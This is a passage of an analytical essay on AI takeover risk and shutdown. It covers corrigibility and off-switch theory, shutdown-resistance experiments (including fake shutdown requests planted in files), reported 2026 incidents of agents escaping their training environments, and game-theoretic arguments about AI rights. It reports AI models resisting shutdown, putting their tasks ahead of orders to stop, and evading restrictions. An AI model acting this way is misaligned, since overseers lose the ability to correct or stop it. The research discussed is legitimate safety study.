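Researchers could in principle make tests more realistic until models no longer recognise them. This would help with most kinds of failure, such as cheating on a task or lying to a user, but it would help least with an attempted takeover, which matters most here. Nobody can safely give an AI a real opportunity to take over the world, so the test has to use a fake one, and an AI capable of a takeover would probably be good at spotting fakes. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that researchers might fool the AI if they had a good enough theory of how it thinks, but safety would then depend on a theory that nobody had tested in the real situation.

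### Whether developers act on warnings

Seeing a failure is only useful if somebody corrects it. Barak expects people to have many shots at making AI safe, but he also wrote that humanity is "perfectly capable of blowing all its shots". Some of his readers thought this was already happening, because developers patch each bad behaviour as it appears without fixing the cause.

Kraus criticises the book for assuming that society will reach superintelligence without noticing the danger. In the book's takeover story, a company hardly tests an AI that can solve the Riemann hypothesis, and nobody suspects the AI when it starts a plague. Kraus expects that visible disruption on the way to superintelligence will cause alarm, which will lead to regulation. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their online supplement that humanity isn't good at responding to shocks. Kraus thinks it would take another book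 to assess that claim.

The events of 2026 provide some evidence for both sides. After the July attack, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into real organisations during tests, announced in August that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI again paused training and other work with its most capable models. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

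These decisions took the companies time and probably cost them money, so it is no longer plausible that developers will ignore every warning. The best example is the shelved release. OpenAI found the fault in its own tests and acted before customers had the model, which is how learning from weaker systems is supposed to work.

The repairs have been less impressive. The Press Trust of India traced the September pause to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around a restriction on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI had restarted its largest run with stronger safeguards about three weeks earlier. The incident was much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI caught it quickly, but an agent had again left the environment its developer had confined it to. OpenAI had evidently improved its response to such incidents faster than it had removed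 its agents' tendency to get around restrictions.

All of these pauses were also voluntary, and a company that pauses loses ground to its competitors. A two-week pause uses up more than a quarter of the typical seven-week lead of a top language model. Anthropic had once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Because leads are so short, that exception could apply most of the time. Anthropic still paused some of its work that summer, but voluntary pauses offer less protection than a binding commitment would.

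Even a developer willing to stop needs to know when it is safe to start again. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, claims that people can't tell which proposed solutions to the alignment problem are right. Kraus calls this rather bold, and it is too strong as a general statement. People can tell whether a remedy stops the failure that prompted it, though they have much more trouble telling whether it will stop the next one.

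### Whether safety work could make the first disaster worse

Developers who repair small failures might also be postponing a large one. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, a philosophy paper with the subtitle "A Climb to Armageddon?", begin with a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet above the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her climb higher first, so that she may die instead of breaking a few bones. You shouldn't give it to her. The philosophers argue that safety work on AI may be like the chalk, and their argument has four premises:

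1. A safety failure will certainly occur.
2. The more powerful you expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse you should expect the result to be.
3. You should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if people do safety work than if they don't.
4. You shouldn't do something if you expect it to make things worse.

The argument's conclusion is that people shouldn't do safety work on AI. Cappelen and colleagues call this highly implausible and offer the argument as a puzzle, though they think it is surprisingly hard to refute. The argument doesn't count against sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't grow more dangerous over time.

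Suppose, for example, that an AI has a 20 per cent chance of failing each year, and that a failure in year *t* does *t* units of damage. On average, its first failure comes in year 5 and does 5 units of damage. If safety work halves the yearly risk to 10 per cent, the first failure comes in year 10 on average, and its expected damage doubles to 10 units.

The result depends on the assumption that the AI must fail in the end. Suppose that safety work also has a probability *s* of preventing failure for good, and otherwise only delays it as before. The expected damage is then

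(1 − *s*) × 10,

which is less than 5 if *s* is more than one half. If a late failure would do 100 units of damage instead of 10, because it would kill everyone, *s* has to be more than 95 per cent. So safety work that only delays failure can do harm, and the more dangerous a late failure would be, the better the chance of lasting success has to be.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three ways to reply. One is to deny that failure is certain, because safety could improve faster than danger grows. The philosophers answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and equipment. They add that safety requires precision and destruction does not, much as hitting the centre of a dartboard is harder than hitting the wall. If AI improves both safety and the power to do harm, that power only has to outpace safety briefly for a failure to occur. These are good reasons to expect some failures,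 but they don't make failure certain, especially under the philosophers' definition, which counts only events directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.

A second reply is that we could reduce the damage when a failure happens, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary precautions such as antiviral drugs. But they doubt that such measures could keep up with an AI that keeps getting more powerful, and some harms, such as deaths, can't be undone. They concede that handles fixed to the rock would be harder to argue against than chalk, since a climber could use them both to climb and to slow her fall.

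A third reply is that the first failure isn't all that matters, partly because people learn from it. The philosophers answer that the same reasoning applies to every later climb, so safety work would make each one end worse. But a climber who learns from one fall may choose an easier route next time or give up climbing, so the same reasoning may not apply. People can also learn a great deal from failures that kill nobody, which the paper doesn't count as failures. One of these, the attack on Hugging Face, led OpenAI to change how it trains its models.

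The argument works better against particular kinds of safety work than against safety work in general. Training that hides a model's bad tendency without removing it resembles the chalk. It makes the AI seem safe, which Cappelen and colleagues point out could attract money and speed up the development of more dangerous systems. Research that exposes a hidden fault while the AI is weak has the opposite effect, because it lets people see a small failure before a large one. The climber example also leaves out the obvious alternative of getting her down. The philosophers mention a ban on some kinds of AI research as a possible consequence of their argument, and anyone who was certain of failure would have more reason to support a ban than to oppose safety work.

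## Keeping the ability to switch it off

The most common reply to premise 4 is that people could always turn a dangerous machine off. Alan Turing considered this idea in a 1951 radio talk, quoted in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). He imagined people keeping thinking machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought that even then the human species ought to feel greatly humbled. Russell is more dismissive, arguing that a superintelligence would think of the switch before anyone reached for it. He therefore compares switching it off to beating the Go program AlphaGo by just putting stones on the right squares.

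Russell's reason is instrumental convergence. A robot told to fetch the coffee can't do so if it is dead, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. The comparison with Go doesn't fit today's models, which developers can stop by ending a program on their own computers. But if premise 2 is true, the first superintelligence could overpower people, and so could probably keep them from switching it off. The reply therefore depends mostly on whether it would try to.

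### Corrigibility

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. They list four requirements. The AI must tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the AI should repair it or at least tell the programmers. It must also preserve their ability to correct it as it changes itself, and build other AIs only if those are corrigible too.

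Programmers could try to stop an AI from resisting shutdown by penalising every kind of resistance they can think of. Soares and colleagues object that an AI with a reason to resist would then look for a kind that the penalties don't cover. They compare this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. They want an AI that has no reason to resist, and they begin with the small problem of getting it to accept a shutdown button.

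### Why a reward for shutting down can fail

The obvious solution is to reward the AI for its task if nobody presses the shutdown button, and for shutting down if somebody does. But the second reward is hard to choose. Suppose that finishing the task is worth 10 to the AI, and that there is an even chance that its programmers will press the button first. By interfering, the AI can lower that chance to 10 per cent or raise it to 90 per cent, but the effort reduces the value of the task to 9. The table shows the AI's expected total reward.

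| Reward for shutting down | Leaves the button alone | Makes a press less likely | Makes a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| 9 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 12 | 11.0 | 9.3 | 11.7 |

With a reward of 5, the AI does best by obstructing its programmers. With a reward of 12, it does best by getting them to press the button, and Soares and colleagues point out that it might deliberately do something harmful to persuade them. It leaves the button alone only if the reward is between 7.75 and 10.25. If interfering lowers the AI's payoff by 0.1 instead of 1, that range shrinks to about 9.8 to 10.0. A superintelligence could probably interfere with little effort, so its programmers would have to get the reward almost exactly right. They would also have to keep adjusting it, because the value of carrying on changes whenever the AI has good or bad luck.

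Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, had proposed making the adjustment automatic. Whenever somebody presses the button, the AI receives whatever it would have expected to gain if nobody had. It then has no reason to spend effort changing the chance of a press. But it also plans as if nobody will ever press the button. If it writes software to run the machinery on a building site, it won't spend even a second making the machinery respond to a shutdown command.

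The AI can also profit from the compensation it gets when its button is pressed. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, its expected payoff is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. Under the formula, an unpressed button is then worth 10, and the AI gets the same amount as compensation after tails, so it gets 10 either way. The arm is harmless, but an AI that couldn't reach its button might commit itself to doing something destructive after every bad outcome, so that people would press it.

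Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose accepting one of the two failures by giving an AI the final goal of being shut down. If it ever escaped human control, it would switch itself off instead of harming anyone, which would also warn people that it had become capable of escaping. They think the danger that it would manipulate people into shutting it down is not so serious. But an AI that can reach its own off switch will use it and do no work, so people would have to keep the switch out of its reach, which would give it a reason to manipulate them.

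### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, tried to give the AI an incentive to let people keep the ability to switch it off. In their game, a robot's only goal is to do what is good for a certain person, but it doesn't know how good the action it is considering would be for them. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

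Suppose the robot thinks that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Switching itself off is worth nothing, and acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If it defers to a person who always judges correctly, a good action goes ahead and a bad one doesn't, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot leaves the switch working because the person's decision gives it information that it needs.

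People make mistakes, however. If the person stops good actions and permits bad ones at the same rate *e*, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*,

which is better than acting at once only while *e* is below 0.4. That limit is also the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts, so in this example it defers only to somebody less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 90 per cent sure the action is good will defer if the person errs less than 10 per cent of the time, and one that is 99 per cent sure requires an error rate below 1 per cent. If it is certain, it gains nothing by deferring even to a perfect judge, and loses by deferring to anyone else. Sometimes it is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery school, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch.

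A superintelligence might give everyone's judgment as little weight as adults give a toddler's. Its designers could make it less confident than the evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes a robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. People do have one advantage, because the robot is uncertain about what is good for them, and they may know more about that than about any other part of its work. However, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a person and an AI that each know things the other doesn't, and finds that giving either of them more information can make the AI defer more or less.

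The most important assumption is that the robot's goal is to do what is good for the person. Soares and colleagues had already described how uncertainty could fail without this assumption. An AI might have the goal of maximising people's feelings of satisfaction but be uncertain how to do it. It would readily learn whether people get more satisfaction from opiates or stimulants, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people. Because it is uncertain only about how to achieve its goal, it wouldn't treat their objections as a sign that the goal is mistaken.

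### Thornley's shutdown problem

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) asks for less than full corrigibility. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about how hard this is to achieve.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) explains one of Thornley's results. An agent can leave its shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. Thornley assumes that the agent has consistent preferences, likes better odds of getting what it prefers, and plans by predicting its own later choices. He also assumes that it cares only about what happens after it tampers with the button, not about the tampering itself. Such an agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one,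 and to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. An earlier version of *The Shutdown Problem* adds that a more patient agent will give up more to influence the button, which is discouraging because developers want AIs that can work patiently on long projects.

Thornley proposes giving the agent no preference between futures of different lengths. It might prefer three coins to two if both take an hour, but have no preference between three coins in an hour and fifty in a day. It would then have no reason to give anything up for more time. He and his colleagues tested the idea on simple agents that collected coins on a small grid and could press a button to make the game last longer. After training, the agents ended up in short and long games about equally often, and collected nearly as many coins as each length allowed.

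Thorstad objects that this can waste almost any amount of value. If the long game offers 100 coins and the short one offers 1, an ordinary agent will always choose the long game, whereas Thornley's will average about 50 coins. Thorstad compares Thornley's agent to a man who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off not having paid his taxes, and who forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. The loss is real, but it comes from removing the agent's interest in running longer, and that interest would give it a reason to resist shutdown. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely an AI is to resist.

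Thorstad thinks nobody has shown that an AI is likely to resist being switched off in the case that matters most, when it is about to cause a catastrophe and people urgently ask it to stop. When his dog finds something disgusting in the street, it drops the thing if he tells it to, even though it would rather eat it. An AI that cares about people could similarly treat an urgent request as evidence that something was badly wrong, and it would also mind disobeying. Thorstad accepts that developers may fail to build an AI that always does what people want. But his dog doesn't always do what he wants either, "but he will not eat me", and he argues that a disobedient AI could likewise still care enough to stop.

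This shows that the theorem alone can't establish premise 4, but it is less reassuring in the case the objection describes, because *p*₄ is the probability that people couldn't correct an AI whose aims already conflict with theirs. The off-switch game and Thorstad's dog both explain why an AI that cares about people would let them stop it. If premise 3 is true because the AI cares too little about people, neither explanation applies, and developers would need to make the AI willing to stop even when its other values are wrong.

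### The maths problems and the shutdown warning

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether existing models would let themselves be stopped. In Thorstad's account, they gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model was told that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

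When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 2 per cent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when they told it more clearly to shut down even if this interrupted its task. The rate fell to 2 per cent only when they told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

A team at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about what people wanted, because they had been told to solve all the problems and then told that they would have to stop. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each set of conditions.

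| Conditions | How often Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown before the warning | 7% |
| Told in advance that it must comply with shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes priority, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown only after it has finished the task | 100% |

The team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, so Gemini's 7 per cent compliance rate doesn't mean that it sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93 per cent of runs. Often it just tried to submit its answers early. In a third of the failures without an advance instruction, its output raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The clearer instructions also worked every time for o3 and the smaller o4-mini.

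The fourth row is the best evidence against a survival instinct, because a model with a strong one should have resisted being wiped and replaced. The team didn't rule out a mild preference for survival, or claim that its instructions would work everywhere. It also didn't test Grok 4. That model's behaviour is the hardest to attribute to ambiguity, because it usually carried on after the researchers had told it to stop even if it was in the middle of its task. Thorstad replies that Grok 4 is one model out of thirteen, and that nobody in the experiment was at risk of harm.

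A reader of the Google DeepMind report argued that attributing the models' behavior to ambiguous instructions missed the point. The models had worked out that shutdown would prevent them from finishing, which is the reasoning Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, and clear instructions merely outweighed it. One of the investigators answered that avoiding shutdown to finish an assigned task is different from a general tendency toward self-preservation. The reader saw no difference, and Russell's example of the coffee robot supports this view, because the robot has no survival instinct either. But in the experiment, a sentence or two of instruction stopped most of these models from resisting. The reader expected that to become harder as developers train models on longer tasks.

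Other experiments are also inconclusive. Fortune (2026) reported in April on a working paper in which seven models disobeyed instructions in order to keep another model from being shut down. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two earlier studies, one of them Anthropic's blackmail tests, and rates the evidence for self-preservation as weakly positive. It concludes that researchers can't yet distinguish self-preservation from simpler reactions to dramatic scenarios.

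### Requests to stop in ordinary work

Another difficulty is that an AI may not know who sent a shutdown request that arrives in the middle of a task. It could come from the person in charge or from somebody who has hidden it in a file the AI is reading. In *ShutdownMod* (2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, therefore gave models a way to check whether a request carried the right digital signature. They inserted shutdown requests into recorded programming sessions and tested seven models in 63,000 trials.

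With the signature check available, the models failed to stop in 0.8 per cent of trials on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on a harder set of command-line tasks and 1.4 per cent on sessions recorded from real developers. The researchers also ran smaller tests without the check, and others in which they planted fake requests in the data. The table gives the results for the command-line tasks.

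| Model | Didn't stop, check available | Didn't stop, no check | Stopped for a fake request, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

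Without the check, models that readily obeyed real requests tended to obey fake ones too. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always stopped when it should have, but anyone who could plant a sentence in its files could usually stop it too. Claude Fable 5 was hard to fool, but it ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine requests. With the check, it ignored none. Some of what looks like resistance is therefore reasonable doubt about who is asking, and better engineering can remove much of it.

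Doubt about whether the request was genuine doesn't explain all the failures, since 61 per cent of those in the developers' sessions came after the check had confirmed that it was. Some may have been mistakes. In nearly a fifth of all the failures in those sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing. In about a quarter, though, the model put its task first. When one order to stop mentioned that its budget was nearly used up, Kimi K3 decided to "quickly apply the fix before running out". It behaved much like Russell's coffee robot, though it was only trying to finish a small repair.

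These low rates come from situations where the model had one chance to respond and no chance to prepare. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated people into never asking it to stop would get a perfect score. They also tested only goals given to the models for the tests, and a model might resist shutdown more strongly to protect a goal it had acquired in training. A superintelligence of the kind Russell describes would prepare before anyone thought of switching it off, and might never give people a reason to try.

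## Good treatment, legal rights and merging with machines

Some optimists rely on an off switch to limit the damage if an AI's aims conflict with people's. Others hope to remove the conflict by treating AIs well, giving them legal rights or merging with them.

### Care as the lesson of Shelley's novel

The French philosopher Bruno Latour gave a well-known argument for good treatment in his 2011 essay "Love Your Monsters". According to the Breakthrough Institute's *The Monsters of Bruno Latour*, he thought that Victor's sin was the fright that made him abandon his creation, not his hubris in creating life, and that people should therefore raise their technologies as they raise children. Latour was writing about the environment. Latour (2015) said he had compared people's reactions to the ecological crisis with the scene in which Victor runs away. Scientific American's *As Frankenstein Turns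 200, Can We Control Our Modern Monsters?* applied the lesson to AI and described OpenAI, which Elon Musk co-founded, as closer to what Latour had in mind.

Eileen Hunt, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, takes the comparison with children further. In WBUR's *What can 'Frankenstein' teach us about AI?*, a radio programme from October 2025, she said she reads the novel as a study of the dangers of child abuse. Shelley's first baby died in March 1815, a little over a year before she began the book, and Hunt thinks Victor's flight reflects the numbness Shelley felt. On this reading, the creature behaved monstrously because it was neglected and abused, not because it was evil from the start. Hunt concludes that if people think of intelligent machines as their children, they owe the machines surroundings in which to develop humanely. She also mentions a 1948 paper in which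 Turing suggested training machines the way people bring up children.

The programme marked the release of Guillermo del Toro's film *Frankenstein*, which tells the story in a similar way. Del Toro gives Victor an abusive father, and Victor abuses the creature in turn. Del Toro also adds a war profiteer who pays for the experiments because he wants to live for ever. He has said he wanted Victor's arrogance to resemble that of "the tech bros". An opinion article about the film, The Star's *Can AI developers avoid Frankenstein's fateful mistake?*, concludes that the "fork in the road comes after creation, not before", and that makers shouldn't walk away from what they create.

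This is a reasonable reading of Shelley, though the main evidence for it is the creature's own account. When it tells Victor, "Make me happy, and I shall again be virtuous", it has already killed a child and wants him to make it a companion. In *A Tale of Frankenstein*, Skidelsky (2024) mentions the idea that an unloved child turns criminal as only one theory of why the creature becomes violent.

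The lesson is harder to apply to AI. The creature wants company and acceptance, which Victor could give it. Minsky's theorem-proving machine has no goal except its proof, and kindness wouldn't lead it to seek fewer computers. Good treatment could therefore prevent a conflict caused by resentment, but not one caused by a machine pursuing its goal without regard for people.

Language models are an intermediate case, because a model that imitates human writing might act out resentment without feeling any. Treating it decently takes little effort and might help. But this would protect people only from imitated resentment, and a model can imitate many other things.

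Care can also mean teaching and supervising an AI, as good parents do with a child. Care of this kind could help with indifference too, but it is another name for alignment, and calling it care doesn't tell developers how to achieve it. OpenAI hadn't abandoned the agents that attacked Hugging Face, since it was testing them at the time. Someone who agrees with Latour could answer that the company neglected them, because it missed several warning signs.

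The Australian ethicist Clive Hamilton, in *Love Your Scapegoats*, answers Latour by changing Shelley's plot. In his version, Frankenstein is only a nervous assistant, and the real creator is his chemistry professor, who glories in the creature instead of running away from it. Hamilton was also writing about the environment, but his version fits AI companies better than Shelley's because they advertise their creations. In the WBUR programme, the philosopher Christopher DiCarlo blamed the race for money and military power. That race gives companies a reason to hurry, however much they care about their models.

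The advice to choose well after creation also assumes there will be time. Parents can correct a child for years before it is strong enough to hurt them. If premise 4 is true, the makers of the first superintelligence would have to finish most of its upbringing before it became superintelligent.

### Rights to trade and own property

Legal rights might influence an AI that doesn't mind how people treat it, as long as it wants something that people can supply. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already do. Peter Salib is a law professor, and Goldstein is one of the two philosophers who modelled a first AI attacking its rivals. They recommend these rights to keep people safe, without assuming that AIs are conscious or deserve them.

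Salib and Goldstein consider an AI that has its own goals, plans strategically and is moderately powerful, so it might win or lose a fight with people. Under present law, a company owns this AI and will want to retrain it or switch it off as soon as the company can get a better-behaved one. The AI can foresee this. They count anything that stops the AI from pursuing its goals, including ordinary retraining, as an attack by people, and anything that stops people from pursuing theirs as an attack by the AI. The table gives their illustrative payoffs.

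| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | AI 1,000, people 1,000 | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| The AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | AI 3,000, people 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and people face the same payoffs. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side also has reason to strike first and to make its victory permanent, because an opponent who survives can strike back. Threatening the AI with punishment would do little to deter it, since it already expects people to switch it off.

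A right not to be switched off seems the obvious remedy, but Salib and Goldstein think it would be fragile. Suppose people go on making the AI work for them but let it keep an amount *x* of the 5,000 they could have gained by attacking. The AI will obey only if *x* is more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting. People will prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone only if

5,000 − *x* > 3,000,

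so *x* has to be between 1,000 and 2,000. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no value of *x* would satisfy both sides. The AI might also doubt the promise, because everything it keeps is a loss to people. And if people expected it to grow stronger, they would have a reason to attack while they could still win.

Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. People might give an AI computing time, for example, in return for a vaccine. Courts can enforce small deals like this, but not a contract not to attack, because a successful attacker would leave nobody to enforce it. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 deals are worth 5,001 to each, more than a successful attack. Property rights let the AI keep what it earns, and the right to sue discourages people from destroying it. With these rights in place, whichever side attacked would give up all future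 deals.

Salib and Goldstein ignore the fact that later gains may count for less, and say that including it would generally just mean that more deals were needed. But sometimes no number of deals is enough. If each deal counts for a fraction *d* of the one before, an endless series of them is worth

3/(1 − *d*),

which is more than 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. That is easy if the two sides make thousands of deals a day and expect to continue for years. It is much harder if either side thinks that trade will soon end.

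Fear could also cause a war that neither side wanted. Even with contracts, an AI that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. If a lasting peace is worth 6,000 to the AI, trading is better only if it thinks the chance of an attack is below 50 per cent. If peace is worth 5,100, the chance has to be below about 9 per cent. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant the rights before AIs are dangerous, to show that humans intend to trade.

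Some evidence suggests that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite a study that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had traded in the past. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade were more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases, people were trading with other people, and neither side could easily do without the other.

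### When human work is worth little

The proposal works only as long as people have something to sell. At first people own all the computers, but once AIs have bought the resources they want, people have only their work to sell. Many economists and others worry that their work will be worth very little when AIs do everything better.

Salib and Goldstein reply that people may remain better than AIs at some jobs for longer than expected, and that comparative advantage could make people worth hiring even after that. They give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of legal work, so she pays a slower accountant $300 to do it. Similarly, an AI that wanted only to discover prime numbers might pay people to look after its servers. Its robots could do the job better, but controlling them would use chips that the AI could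 use to find primes instead.

An AI can gain by hiring people only if it is short of something they don't need, such as advanced chips. If it were short of energy, which people need to live, it would do better to do the work itself, take over the world's power supply and, in Salib and Goldstein's words, "let humans starve in the dark".

Some of Goertzel's readers pointed out that even an AI short of chips might gain more by taking than by trading. Suppose a worker's services are worth 3 a day to the AI, and it could get 10 a day from the land, metal and energy the worker uses. The AI then does better by robbing the worker than by hiring them, unless robbing them costs it more than 7 a day. Salib and Goldstein's model leaves out this comparison because it lets the gains from trade grow forever but gives the winner of a war a fixed 5,000, even though an AI that had won could also keep growing.

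The losses from a war therefore matter as much as the value of human work, and they shrink as the AI becomes stronger. In another of their examples, a war would destroy a fifth of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side could expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer an equal division. If the AI's chance of winning were 99 per cent, it could expect about 79 per cent, and people could keep the peace only by giving it nearly four-fifths of everything.

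Salib and Goldstein accept that giving an AI rights would achieve nothing if it could easily defeat people and had no use for them. "We are dead either way," they write. They think that even a superintelligence might not be that powerful. But premise 2 is about one that could decide what happens to people, so their proposal is weakest in the case that matters most to the objection.

Legal rights could do more good with the weaker AIs that come before superintelligence, by preventing a war with them. But such an AI might use the years of peace to earn money, buy computing power and become strong enough to win. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid AIs to invest in weapons or to improve themselves without human oversight, and would deny them the rights to privacy and to copy themselves. An AI with property has something to lose, so fines could deter it, which they can't do under present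 law. However, regulators would have to catch AIs that might be very good at hiding what they do.

### Merging with machines

Kurzweil expects people to become part of the superintelligence. If they do, it would not be a separate party that could turn on them. He predicts that computers will match human intelligence in about 2029, and that tiny devices in the brain will connect people's thinking to them during the 2030s, before his date for the singularity.

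Even on this timetable, human-level AI arrives before anybody can merge with it. If its capability then doubled every four months, it would be 512 (2^9) times as capable after three years. The delay could easily be longer, because developers can update a program in weeks, while a brain implant requires surgery and years of trials. In 2024 the first person to receive an implant from Musk's company Neuralink, a paralysed man, could use it to move a cursor on a screen, which is still far from sharing a mind with a computer.

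Advanced AI might shorten the delay. Salib and Goldstein suggest that AIs would have a reason to develop better connections between brains and computers, because people could then do more valuable work for them. But people would then be relying on AIs already more capable than they were to design devices for their brains. Merging could make people safe only if they already knew that these AIs were trustworthy.

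Merging might not remove the conflict even if it came first. Suppose the machine half of a merged mind starts out equal to the biological half and doubles in capability every year. After ten years, the biological half would contribute only one part in 1,025 of the mind's total capability. The person might still be in charge, since a simple desire can direct a great deal of thought, but only if the machine half served that desire. Developers would therefore still have to solve the alignment problem for the machine half.

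Some people would also merge before others, and many might refuse. The first superintelligence could then be an enhanced billionaire or soldier, whose aims might conflict with everyone else's as badly as a machine's would. Avoiding this would require most people to merge at about the same time, before any separate AI surpassed them.

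## Deciding whether the risk is worth taking

Someone can accept that all four premises may be true and still want people to build a superintelligence, because a good outcome might be worth the risk. That depends on how likely a catastrophe is, how much people would lose in one, and what they could do instead of building now.

### The break-even rule

Suppose that a successful superintelligence would bring a benefit *G* compared with never building one, and that a catastrophe would bring a loss *C*. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, building is worth (1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *C* on average. This is better than never building only if

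*p* < *G*/(*G* + *C*).

The limit is 50 per cent if the loss, *C*, would be as large as the benefit, *G*, 10 per cent if *C* is nine times *G*, and 1 per cent if *C* is 99 times *G*.

People can also build later. If *C* is nine times *G* and the risk is 10 per cent, building now is worth

0.9*G* − 0.1 × 9*G* = 0.

If waiting would halve the risk, building later is worth

0.95*G* − 0.05 × 9*G* = 0.5*G*,

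minus whatever the delay costs. Waiting is therefore worth a cost of up to half of *G*. More generally, a delay that lowers the risk from *p* to *q* is worth up to (*p* − *q*) × (*G* + *C*).

An optimist who shows that the risk is below the break-even limit has therefore shown that building is better than never building, but not that we should build at once. At 8 per cent, building now would be worth 0.2*G*, but it would still be worth giving up as much as 0.4*G* to halve the risk first.

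### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

The best-known estimates of *p* come from a series of surveys by the research group AI Impacts. For its main question in 2023, the group asked AI researchers for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2026 paper on a Harvard audience. The 1,321 researchers who answered that version of the question gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent.

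AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the organisers sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at leading AI venues. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. The median estimate of the risk had doubled to 10 per cent, and the mean was higher, at 18.3 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents put the risk at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

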